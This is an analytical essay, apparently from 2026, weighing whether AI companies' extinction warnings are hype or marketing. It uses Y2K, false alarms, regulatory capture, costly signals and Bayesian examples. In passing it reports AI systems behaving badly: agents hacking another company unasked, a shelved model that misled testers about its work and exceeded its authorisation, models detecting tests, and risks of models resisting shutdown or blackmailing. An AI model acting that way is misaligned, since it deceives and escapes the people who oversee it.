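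Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that protect these promises. Four concern what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between countries, human survival and ethics. If AGI has no agreed definition, a company can announce that it has arrived or say that the real thing is still to come, and if no date is set, the company can't miss a deadline. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits. Profits can be checked, but they measure how well a product sells rather than how intelligent it is.

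Even forecasts with dates can be hard to check. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and five thousand is 2038. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, a forecast that no date could disprove. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was more specific in 2011 when he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, although people may still disagree in 2028 about whether AGI has arrived.

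Ambiguous words can also protect a claim from criticism. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coin the term "glosslighting" for using words that have both a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. "Alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but engineers often measure it by something much narrower, such as how well a model fits people's recorded preferences. A speaker can impress the public with the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects, sometimes without intending to mislead anyone. People who warn about AI can do this too. A researcher may say that a model "deceived" its testers and, when challenged, explain that he meant only that its output misled them.

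Belsunces Gonçalves counts warnings of extinction as part of deep hype, because they make AGI seem urgent and inevitable and make technology leaders look like its responsible guardians. He is right that a warning without a date is hard to refute, but a claim that nobody can check yet may still be true. Reassurances are also hard to check, since nobody can yet test a promise that people will keep superintelligence under control. He also writes that AGI is not technically feasible, although elsewhere in the paper he treats its feasibility as controversial. His argument that the warnings are fictions depends on settling that controversy in the sceptics' favour.

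### The argument from failed promises

Many sceptics don't examine the case for AI risk in detail, because they have heard big claims about technology before. Vinay Prasad, an American physician, argued this way in September 2026. He accepts that the people who say AI might kill everyone believe it, but says he has "heard many incorrect prophecies", including that by 2015 doctors would use a patient's genes to choose the right blood pressure pill. Timothy Caulfield, who studies hype in genetics, describes how the field's promoters first promised a revolution in gene therapy, then one based on genes that predict disease, and then personalised medicine.

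Technology companies have a similar record. Musk called self-driving "almost" a solved problem in 2015, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2017 that self-driving cars were possible "right now". Cryptocurrency promoters promised to replace banks. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 after the metaverse, a shared virtual world that most people still don't visit. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns that it threatens humanity, said AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He said hospitals should therefore stop training radiologists, but they still train and hire them.

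The argument is that people who make grand claims about new technology are usually wrong, so those who make grand claims about AI are probably wrong too. That's a sensible starting point for someone who can't judge the technical case. But showing that such people are usually wrong requires counting successes as well as failures, and these examples are on the list because they failed. The list also mixes different kinds of error. Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, so Musk and Huang were right that the technology would come but wrong about when. AI has also met some expectations. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published evidence that larger language models perform better, and the success of ChatGPT then strengthened their case. Even New Lines Magazine, which compared AI hype with the excitement over cryptocurrency, thought AI had much more substance.

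Even if nine out of ten grand claims about a technology's power fail, a sceptic could still give a 10% chance to the claim that AI will become far more capable. Bob did so in the earlier example, and his total risk of catastrophe was still 1.5%. Few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. Much of what concerned people say is also consistent with catastrophe being unlikely. Hubinger, for example, could give his figure and still think that humanity will probably survive.

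It's also unclear what we can infer about AI's dangers from exaggerated claims about its benefits. Both depend on AI becoming powerful, so a record of exaggerating what technology can do is a reason to doubt that AI will become powerful. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a powerful system. Promoters who exaggerate benefits may well play down dangers. Intemann describes excited press coverage in 2016 of a stem cell treatment that seemed to help a stroke patient walk again. Both the coverage and the published study emphasised that the treatment was safe, although six of the eighteen patients had suffered serious adverse effects.

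Past warnings would be a better comparison than past promises, but they don't give a clear answer either. Some, like the one about blood-pressure drugs, were overstated. Every prediction of human extinction so far has been wrong, but nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

### The year 2000 bug

Prasad asks whether AI will kill us all "or is this Y2K?" Y2K was the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would read "00" as 1900. The fault was real. A US missile warning system malfunctioned when its operators set the clocks forward in a test, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*. About a year before the date, 59% of Americans in a Time/CNN poll reported by Newsday were somewhat or very concerned. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion preparing, according to Down To Earth's *If you think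 the millennium bug was a hoax*. Umpleby (2001) reports that almost nothing then happened, which surprised people who had followed the subject.

Either the repairs worked, or they were mostly unnecessary. Either would lead to a quiet New Year in countries that prepared, so those countries can't show which explanation is right. Countries that did little are more useful. A writer quoted in ERP Today's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?* thanks Italy for doing "absolutely nothing" and so exposing the whole affair as an expensive farce. Down To Earth replies that software makers sent their repairs all over the world, so countries that prepared protected those that didn't. That is a good answer for standard software, but it is less convincing for programs that Italian organisations had written themselves, which no foreign supplier would have repaired.

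There was also evidence before the deadline. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that the research firm Gartner expected about 30% of the failures to happen before 2000, as computers began to process future dates. An unprepared country heading for a hundred serious failures should therefore have seen about thirty of them early. As 1999 went on without serious incidents, a minority of experts predicted that even organisations that had done little would be fine, because most could fix problems as they came up. The best reading is probably that the bug was real and some systems needed repair, but the predictions of widespread chaos among the unprepared were wrong. Ten years later, the computer managers interviewed in CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* still disagreed.

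Warnings about AI would be harder to judge afterwards than warnings about Y2K. If 2036 arrives without a catastrophe, people who were worried can credit safety research and regulation, and sceptics can say there was never much danger. After Y2K, people could look at countries such as Italy that had prepared less. There may be no such comparison for AI, because an AI that escaped control in one country could threaten all of them. Engineers could also test for Y2K faults in advance by setting a computer's clock forward, but AI developers can test only the models that exist today.

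### What false alarms do to later warnings

Research on weather warnings gives mixed support to the common assumption that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. In 1996, two hurricanes prompted evacuation orders on the coast of South Carolina and then struck elsewhere. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people there afterward and found that the false alarms had little influence on their decisions about whether to leave. But in 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false.

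Storms come often enough for residents to learn how reliable the forecasters are. People can't learn this way from warnings of human extinction, so they may judge them by their experience of other warnings, such as Y2K. One reader told Prasad that Y2K had killed what little trust they had in the media. Intemann argues that exaggeration can damage trust in scientists even when nobody believes it. If so, careless warnings about AI could make people less willing to listen to careful ones.

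### Four questions for a claim

Arguing about whether a claim is "hype" is often less useful than asking what the claim is, what time frame it covers, what evidence supports it, and what would count against it. The same questions should be asked of reassurances. The table applies them to two warnings and two dismissals. Its quotation from Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, comes from Belsunces Gonçalves.

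| Claim | What it says | By when | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks: developers can't make models behave as intended | Control is failing in existing systems | Now | The hacks of summer 2026 | New models repeatedly behaving well in hard tests set by outsiders |
| Hogarth: "God-like AI" could bring the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race" | Either of two very different outcomes is possible | No date | None in the sentence | Nothing obvious |
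| Prasad: a virus made with AI is unlikely to kill everyone | A virus would struggle to stay both very deadly and very infectious | Any time | The Omicron variant of COVID spread more easily but was less deadly | A virus that stays deadly in animals as it spreads |
| Michael: the warnings are a "doom loop" | The people who worry are feeding their own fear | No date | None in the phrase | Nothing obvious |

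Marks' warning and Prasad's dismissal are the strong ones because other people can check them, though they may still be wrong. A biologist could answer Prasad that a virus comes under pressure to become milder only if killing people stops it from spreading, and that one which spreads for weeks before it kills would face little such pressure. That would be a useful argument to have, whereas the phrase "doom loop" contains no claim to dispute. Both claims are also narrow. Marks' warning doesn't cover extinction, and Prasad's dismissal covers only one of the ways AI might kill people.

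Hubinger's warning does well on the first two questions, but it is hard to say what would count against it. Suppose Hubinger puts the risk at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive in 2036, her confidence in the sceptic should rise only from 50% to about 53%, because both expected humanity to survive. Hubinger could make his warning much easier to test by saying what he expects AI systems to do by 2028 and which results would lead him to lower his estimate.

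## Whether warnings serve the companies that give them

Listeners who can't test a warning often ask what the speaker gains by giving it. Anthropic could gain a great deal. In June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned, it announced that it had submitted draft papers for a public sale of shares. The shares began trading on 19 November at a price that valued the company at about $2 trillion, and its seven founders own about a tenth of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The quarter of Americans who think AI leaders talk about extinction as marketing have an obvious reason for their suspicion.

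### The marketing argument

Some people argue that AI companies' warnings deserve little belief because the companies gain more from them than they lose. In their view, a technology that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful, and people pay for power, so talk of extinction attracts customers and investors. They think it also persuades governments to write rules that suit the companies.

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes a careful version of this argument. He thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", because the most valuable companies in history have to look as if they sell its most powerful technology. He doesn't claim that the risk is fake or that Coxon lied. A customer who hears that AI could end civilisation may feel certain that it can handle routine tasks such as answering her emails. The companies are spending huge sums on an unproven business,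 so they need people to expect something extraordinary, and the warnings help create that expectation even if nobody intends it.

On Serazio's version of the argument, a company can benefit from its warnings even if it believes them, just as a baker who loves his own bread can sell more of it by saying so. But this version doesn't support the conclusion many people want, that the risk isn't real. If a warning can be true and also work as an advertisement, showing that it works as one doesn't make the risk any less likely.

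A column in the Indian business newspaper Mint goes further. Its author, who writes about persuasion, thinks AI companies' publicists know that extinction gets more attention than good news, and that the companies want to be both arsonists and firefighters. He adds that the people shaping the story avoid blaming any particular company, so that no company's share sale suffers. But Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI by name. The column also treats the $5 billion fine that Facebook paid after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of its users' data, as an investment in looking influential. If a fine that large counts as advertising, it is hard to think of any expense that would be evidence against the theory.

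### Whether danger sells

What makes a product dangerous doesn't always make it more powerful or valuable. Bad brakes make a car more dangerous, but buyers won't pay more for them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they showed great skill at hacking and also did something nobody had asked them to do. A bank considering giving agents access to its accounts might be impressed by the skill and still refuse. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), thinks the more immediate question for investors is whether misbehaving models will stop Anthropic from growing.

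AI companies mostly leave extinction out when they are openly selling. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and enterprise. The commercials show people using AI to organise book clubs and write children's fan letters. In Anthropic's video for investors, Dario Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" and also said the company had to manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Serazio could answer that the warnings persuade people because they don't look like commercials, which may be true but makes the effect harder to find.

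Companies can sell safety more easily than danger. Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Associated Press reporters, in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, call AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point. A warning about AI in general can help a company that then presents itself as the careful one. This fits Anthropic fairly well, but it fits OpenAI less well, at least since OpenAI's own agents became the best-known example of the problem.

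The Obsolete Newsletter collected public statements by the heads of big technology companies in late 2024 and found that Elon Musk was the only current leader who had said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia dismissed the idea or played it down, although all three companies were making a great deal of money from AI. If talk of extinction sold AI, they should have been giving the same warnings.

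But a new company needs attention more than Nvidia does. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, after OpenAI had become a commercial success, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. A reader of the newsletter commented that someone would behave just this way if he had used the danger to raise money and dropped it once reassurance was more profitable. The newsletter's author largely agreed that this may have happened, but guessed that Altman had believed his 2015 warning.

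Altman has since changed his tone again. In September 2026 he told Fortune that a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. We can't tell from his words alone whether the summer's hacks changed his mind or whether he needed to sound responsible because his company's agents had just attacked another company.

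### What the warnings cost

The newsletter Big Technology argues that if the September warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure, because they gave politicians a reason to call for pauses just when the companies needed to grow quickly.

Some of the drawbacks for the companies are easy to find. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that a Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents and that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. The Korea Times suggests that AI may have helped the Democrats, many of whom are sceptical of data centres, make large gains in the midterm elections. It's hard to say how much of this came from the warnings, since the hacks and the data centres would have caused trouble without them.

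The law gives companies a more direct reason to keep quiet. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Plaintiffs usually struggle to prove that a company knew about a danger. When a company's own head of alignment research has publicly put the chance of human extinction above 10%, they already have much of that proof.

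The share sale tested the claim that warnings would drive investors away, and the warnings didn't ruin it. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83. It sold 1.127 billion shares at that price, according to Anthropic (2026), which comes to about $93.5 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* reports that investors had ordered several times as many shares as the company was offering.

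The warnings may not have helped either. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, and investors hardly need warnings about extinction to want shares in a company growing that fast. Nobody knows what they would have paid if Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing. The companies may gain on balance from such warnings, but the people who claim this have not shown it, and Big Technology hasn't shown the reverse.

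The worry is also older than the companies. Their commercial motives can't explain why Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, who turned down a career in Big Tech, warns about extinction. Bengio has an interest of his own, because he now leads LawZero, a non-profit that needs donors who take the danger seriously. But he doesn't profit if his warnings raise the price of Anthropic's shares.

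### Regulatory capture

Critics also accuse AI companies of frightening governments into writing rules that hurt their competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets its regulators to serve it instead of the public.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state rules that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

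Rules can hurt small companies more than large ones. If a law made every AI developer spend $2 million a year on audits, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would lose a fifth of it, while the cost would barely affect Anthropic. But the effect depends heavily on which companies the law covers. The month before Sacks's post, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom $2 million would be less than 0.4% of revenue, so a company that wanted to crush start-ups would have picked a different law.

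Other rules would do more to help the companies that warn about AI. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers who publish their models for anyone to download. A rule that made developers responsible for every copy of a model would hardly affect a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it could make publishing a model impossible.

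AI companies have also supported two California bills: SB 813, which deals with private bodies that would check AI systems, and AB 1405, which deals with the registration of AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers who passed the checks some protection from lawsuits. That protection would benefit companies that could lose a lot in court, and they could get it most easily if lawmakers were already worried about AI.

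The companies have also fought regulation. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a strict safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Their opposition shows that they don't welcome every rule that follows from fear of AI. They could still be trying to capture their regulator, since a company doing that would fight a strict bill and support a mild one.

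The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances like this "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they removed legal competition. The bootleggers' profits were a good reason to read the law closely, but they had no bearing on whether drinking was bad for people. Similarly, someone who suspects Anthropic of regulatory capture should want exemptions for small firms and auditors whom the companies don't choose, but her suspicion isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

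### How much an interested warning should count

Someone who hears an AI company's warning can learn something by asking how likely the warning would have been if there were no danger. Suppose she starts with a 5% belief that the danger is real. She thinks the company would give a warning with a probability of 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't, because warnings are good for business either way. The warning should then raise her belief to about 7%.

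Imagine 1,000 worlds like hers. The danger is real in 50 of them, and the company warns in 30 of those. In the other 950 there is no danger, but the company warns in 380. She has heard a warning, so she is in one of the 410 worlds where the company warns, and the danger is real in only 30 of them. Her estimate of the chance that the danger is real should rise from 5% to about 7%.

Now suppose the warning comes from someone who would lose a great deal by giving it. He would still give it with a probability of 0.6 if the danger is real, but with a probability of only 0.05 if it isn't. The false warnings fall from 380 to about 48, and her belief should rise to about 39%. Both speakers are equally likely to warn when the danger is real, so the difference in her belief comes entirely from how often they warn when it isn't.

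The company's warning is weak evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. Many people who accept the marketing argument treat it as evidence of safety and end up less worried than if the company had said nothing. That would make sense only if companies warned more often when the danger was unreal. Tobacco companies give this idea some support, since they spent decades denying that cigarettes were harmful. A sceptic could say that companies with deadly products keep quiet, so a company that talks about death probably has a harmless one. But admitting that cigarettes cause cancer scares off today's smokers, whereas the extinction warnings are mostly about future models, so a customer can believe them and keep using today's Claude.

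These figures are invented, and the 0.05 should be treated with the most caution. It assumes that the speaker warns only if the danger is real, but he is responding to his own belief that it is real. Giving up a lot of money shows that he believes it, but he could still be mistaken. The more likely such honest mistakes are, the higher the figure should be. Several warnings from one company also count for less than they seem to. If three independent speakers each gave the stronger warning, her belief would rise to about 99%, but Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked at the same place and knew much the same things.

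### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give people buying its shares, on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus from earlier that year. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them or gave them a high degree of autonomy. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also wrote that models could "resist shutdown" and use blackmail, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

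This looks like powerful testimony, because lying in such a document is illegal. Before the filing, the website The State of AI pointed out that talk of extinction had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic for five years, and that officers and directors would now have to sign it.

But the law mainly punishes companies for leaving risks out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales quoted by CBS News, notes that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Once Anthropic's staff had talked about extinction on X, its lawyers would have been foolish not to mention it, however unlikely they thought it was. Anthropic would almost certainly have included this passage whether or not the danger is real, so the passage should hardly change anyone's belief about the danger.

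Anthropic made a less dramatic but more informative admission in the draft that journalists saw in September. It wrote that its models may notice when somebody is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This is about existing models and makes the company's reassurances less convincing, so it is hard to see as a boast. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which quotes the passage, also notes that Anthropic gave no figure for its spending on safety. Anthropic had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Both sides can cite that figure, because it represents real money spent on a problem that a cynical company could have ignored, but is a small share for people who think the problem could kill everyone.

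### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that wouldn't be worth taking for someone who didn't mean it. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. Employers can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if he learned nothing useful, as long as less able workers would find it much harder to get one. If a degree were equally hard for everyone to get, employers would learn nothing from it, no matter how hard it was.

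For AI warnings, this means looking for actions that someone who privately thought the danger was nonsense would have avoided. Coxon's resignation is a good example, because someone who didn't believe his own warning would probably have waited two more months for his shares. Leaving when he did makes it much more likely that he was sincere, but, as with the 0.05, it can't show that he is right.

OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool in October, but a day before its annual developer conference it announced that the model wasn't good enough. Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety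 concerns*). In tests it had sometimes misled people about what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

OpenAI must have lost something by the delay. But customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might well have held the model back too. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later. OpenAI gave the new model its "critical" rating for cybersecurity risk. It was also the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up further AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские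 модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Shelving GPT-6.1 is fairly good evidence that OpenAI takes disobedient models seriously as a product problem, but much weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction.

Altman's other sacrifice was smaller than it looked. On 12 September he said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, citing its safety work as a reason. But his chief financial officer had already told employees in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, and the New York Times had reported in June that the company was considering that delay, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut*. If OpenAI would have made the same decision without the danger, the decision isn't evidence about the danger.

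In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, which could count as a sign of sincerity because keeping the promise might have hurt its business. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is one of the best pieces of evidence for the marketing argument, because the pledge made Anthropic look responsible while it demanded little, and Anthropic removed it when keeping it might have become a burden. The company's defenders can reply with Marks's argument for continuing development, that a pause by one company gives the lead to a less careful one. Either a sincere or a cynical company could have dropped the pledge for that reason, so dropping it doesn't prove cynicism,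 but it does mean that listeners should give little weight to Anthropic's promises about what it will do later.

Amodei made another such promise on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company would pace the training and release of its systems, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the promise at length. Making the promise cost him nothing that day, but it would become a costly signal if Anthropic one day kept a profitable model off the market for months and lost customers to OpenAI.

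### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies have sometimes held back models, and critics have often called this publicity. The suspicion is strongest when the restriction is short. In September 2026, OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The company gave it first to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days". A company gives up almost nothing by waiting a few days, and the wait makes its product sound important. Two earlier restrictions lasted longer.

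In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It said it wasn't sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking attention.

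The case for caution weakened in August 2019, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, researchers at Cornell had found that people thought the model's writing fairly credible, and a team at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt it to produce propaganda. The fear was therefore reasonable but premature. People now remember GPT-2 mostly as a false alarm, and sceptics still bring it up when a company says that a model is dangerous.

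Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Its claim was much more specific than OpenAI's had been. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave about fifty organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

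Other people could check some of this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and found that it solved 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. AISLE, a firm that sells AI security tools, gave small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code and reported that they could recognise several of the same flaws. This qualifies Anthropic's claim but doesn't refute it, because recognising a flaw in a marked passage is far easier than finding it among millions of lines.

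Reactions were as divided as in 2019. Governments and banks treated the announcement as urgent, while Altman, who headed Anthropic's main competitor, called it fear-based marketing. A few months later, his own company restricted a model over hacking concerns.

The restriction also had commercial advantages. It made Anthropic a partner of some of the world's largest companies, and a company short of computing power might have limited access anyway. But the claim about the model's abilities largely held up in outside testing. Someone who dismissed Mythos Preview because GPT-2 had been a false alarm would have misjudged what it could do. That mistake would not have extended to the risk of extinction, since neither company had said that these models could cause it.

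### Interests on every side

If profit is a reason to discount warnings, it is also a reason to discount reassurances. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about AI and that it was no different from how microwaves work. Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and a pause in training would have cost it a great deal. Suppose there was a 90% chance that he would say this if AI were not dangerous, and an 80% chance if it were. A listener who had put the probability of danger at 5% should then lower it to about 4.5%. In this example, his reassurance and the interested company's warning both deserve some weight, but the reassurance deserves even less than the warning.

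There is unusually direct evidence of a motive behind Mark Zuckerberg's dismissals of AI risk. Asked in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Two years earlier he had invited Musk to meet him, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which The Obsolete Newsletter cites, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm with AI. He may also have sincerely thought that Musk was wrong. People who dismiss Coxon or Amodei as salesmen usually won't grant that they may be sincere too.

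Sacks invests in start-ups, so he had a reason to dislike state rules however dangerous AI was. Ng discloses that he builds AI businesses and supports open models. He advises readers to judge policies on their merits because anyone's real motives are hard to guess. It is less clear which message benefits investors such as Google and Amazon. Each owns roughly a tenth of Anthropic and also sells its own AI, so they would profit from whichever message led to more AI sales.

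Campaigners and writers also have stakes, though smaller ones. Ng points out that someone who persuades lawmakers to regulate AI may then sell help with following the regulations. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls the September warnings critical hype and suspects that the companies want to capture regulators, although he thinks AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure is a serious risk. He was writing for Pull The Plug, a British campaign that asks its readers for donations and benefits from distrust of the companies whether or not extinction is likely. The writer behind The Obsolete Newsletter was working on a book about the race to build superintelligence, and the Mint columnist has published one about persuasion.

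Few speakers have no stake, but listeners can look for people who say something against their own interest. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, may have done so in a 2023 television interview, when he said that the downside of AI was that humanity could at some point lose control of it. Google hadn't built its reputation on warnings, and it opposed SB 1047 the following year. The interviewer's voiceover explained that Pichai meant control over disinformation and fake images, so it isn't clear whether his remark went against his interest.

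## How unequal experience of AI divides opinion

People judge warnings about AI partly by what they have seen it do, and they have seen very different things. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, wrote on X that there was "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He thought that people who laugh at AI and people who are awed by it have often used different systems.

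### Old chatbots and new agents

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Karpathy thinks two groups of people are talking past each other about AI. The first group tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their opinion of AI. The second pays as much as $200 a month for the newest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research.

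Karpathy's example of what the first group sees is a set of popular videos in which ChatGPT's voice mode fumbles the question of whether to drive or walk to the car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of ChatGPT. When he asked how recent its knowledge was, it said April 2024. People naturally assume that an AI they can speak to is the smartest one, so many who laughed at the videos probably thought they were seeing the best AI available. In the same month, according to Karpathy, Codex could work on its own for an hour and reorganise an entire program, or find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system.

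Few people belong to the second group. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that about a quarter used chatbots daily and that searching for information was among the most common uses.

There may be more than two groups, though. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) describes "resisters", who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. Someone who refuses to use AI may therefore know more about it than someone who uses it every day to write emails.

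### Why AI improves most where answers can be checked

Karpathy's second reason is that even the newest models have improved unevenly. Someone who pays for the best one and asks it for advice or help with a letter may notice little progress.

This has to do with how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check the result automatically, for example by running a program's tests or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Nobody has an equally reliable test for a wedding speech or career advice. The Decoder mentions rumours in 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend this training to every field, but nothing concrete had appeared by April 2026. Karpathy adds that developers put more effort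 into coding than chat because companies pay more for it.

AI models improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming. An office manager and a programmer could therefore use the same model on the same day, disagree about how good it is, and both be right. Hacking is also easy to check, since an attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. It is therefore among the abilities that improve fastest, and it is one of those that frighten people most, but most users never see a model do it.

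Sceptics can draw the opposite lesson from this unevenness. If AI improves only at tasks that a computer can mark, it may become a brilliant programmer but remain poor at strategy or judging people, skills it would presumably need to take over the world. The usual reply is that a brilliant programmer could help build AI that is better at everything else. Whether that works depends on how much of AI research consists of tasks a computer can mark, such as making a program run faster, and how much depends on choosing a good question, which nobody can mark automatically.

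### What three tests found

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's own reports, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when it ran with extra software, partly designed by OpenAI, that helped it keep track of what it had done. The 62.7% score is the fair one to compare with earlier models, but a customer who wants a job done will use whatever software works best.

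FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, the research institute Epoch AI corrected the test because 42% of all FrontierMath problems contained errors. Those errors may have lowered the early scores, but not by much. If they made 42% of the Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a model that scored 5% on the whole set would have solved about 9% of the sound problems.

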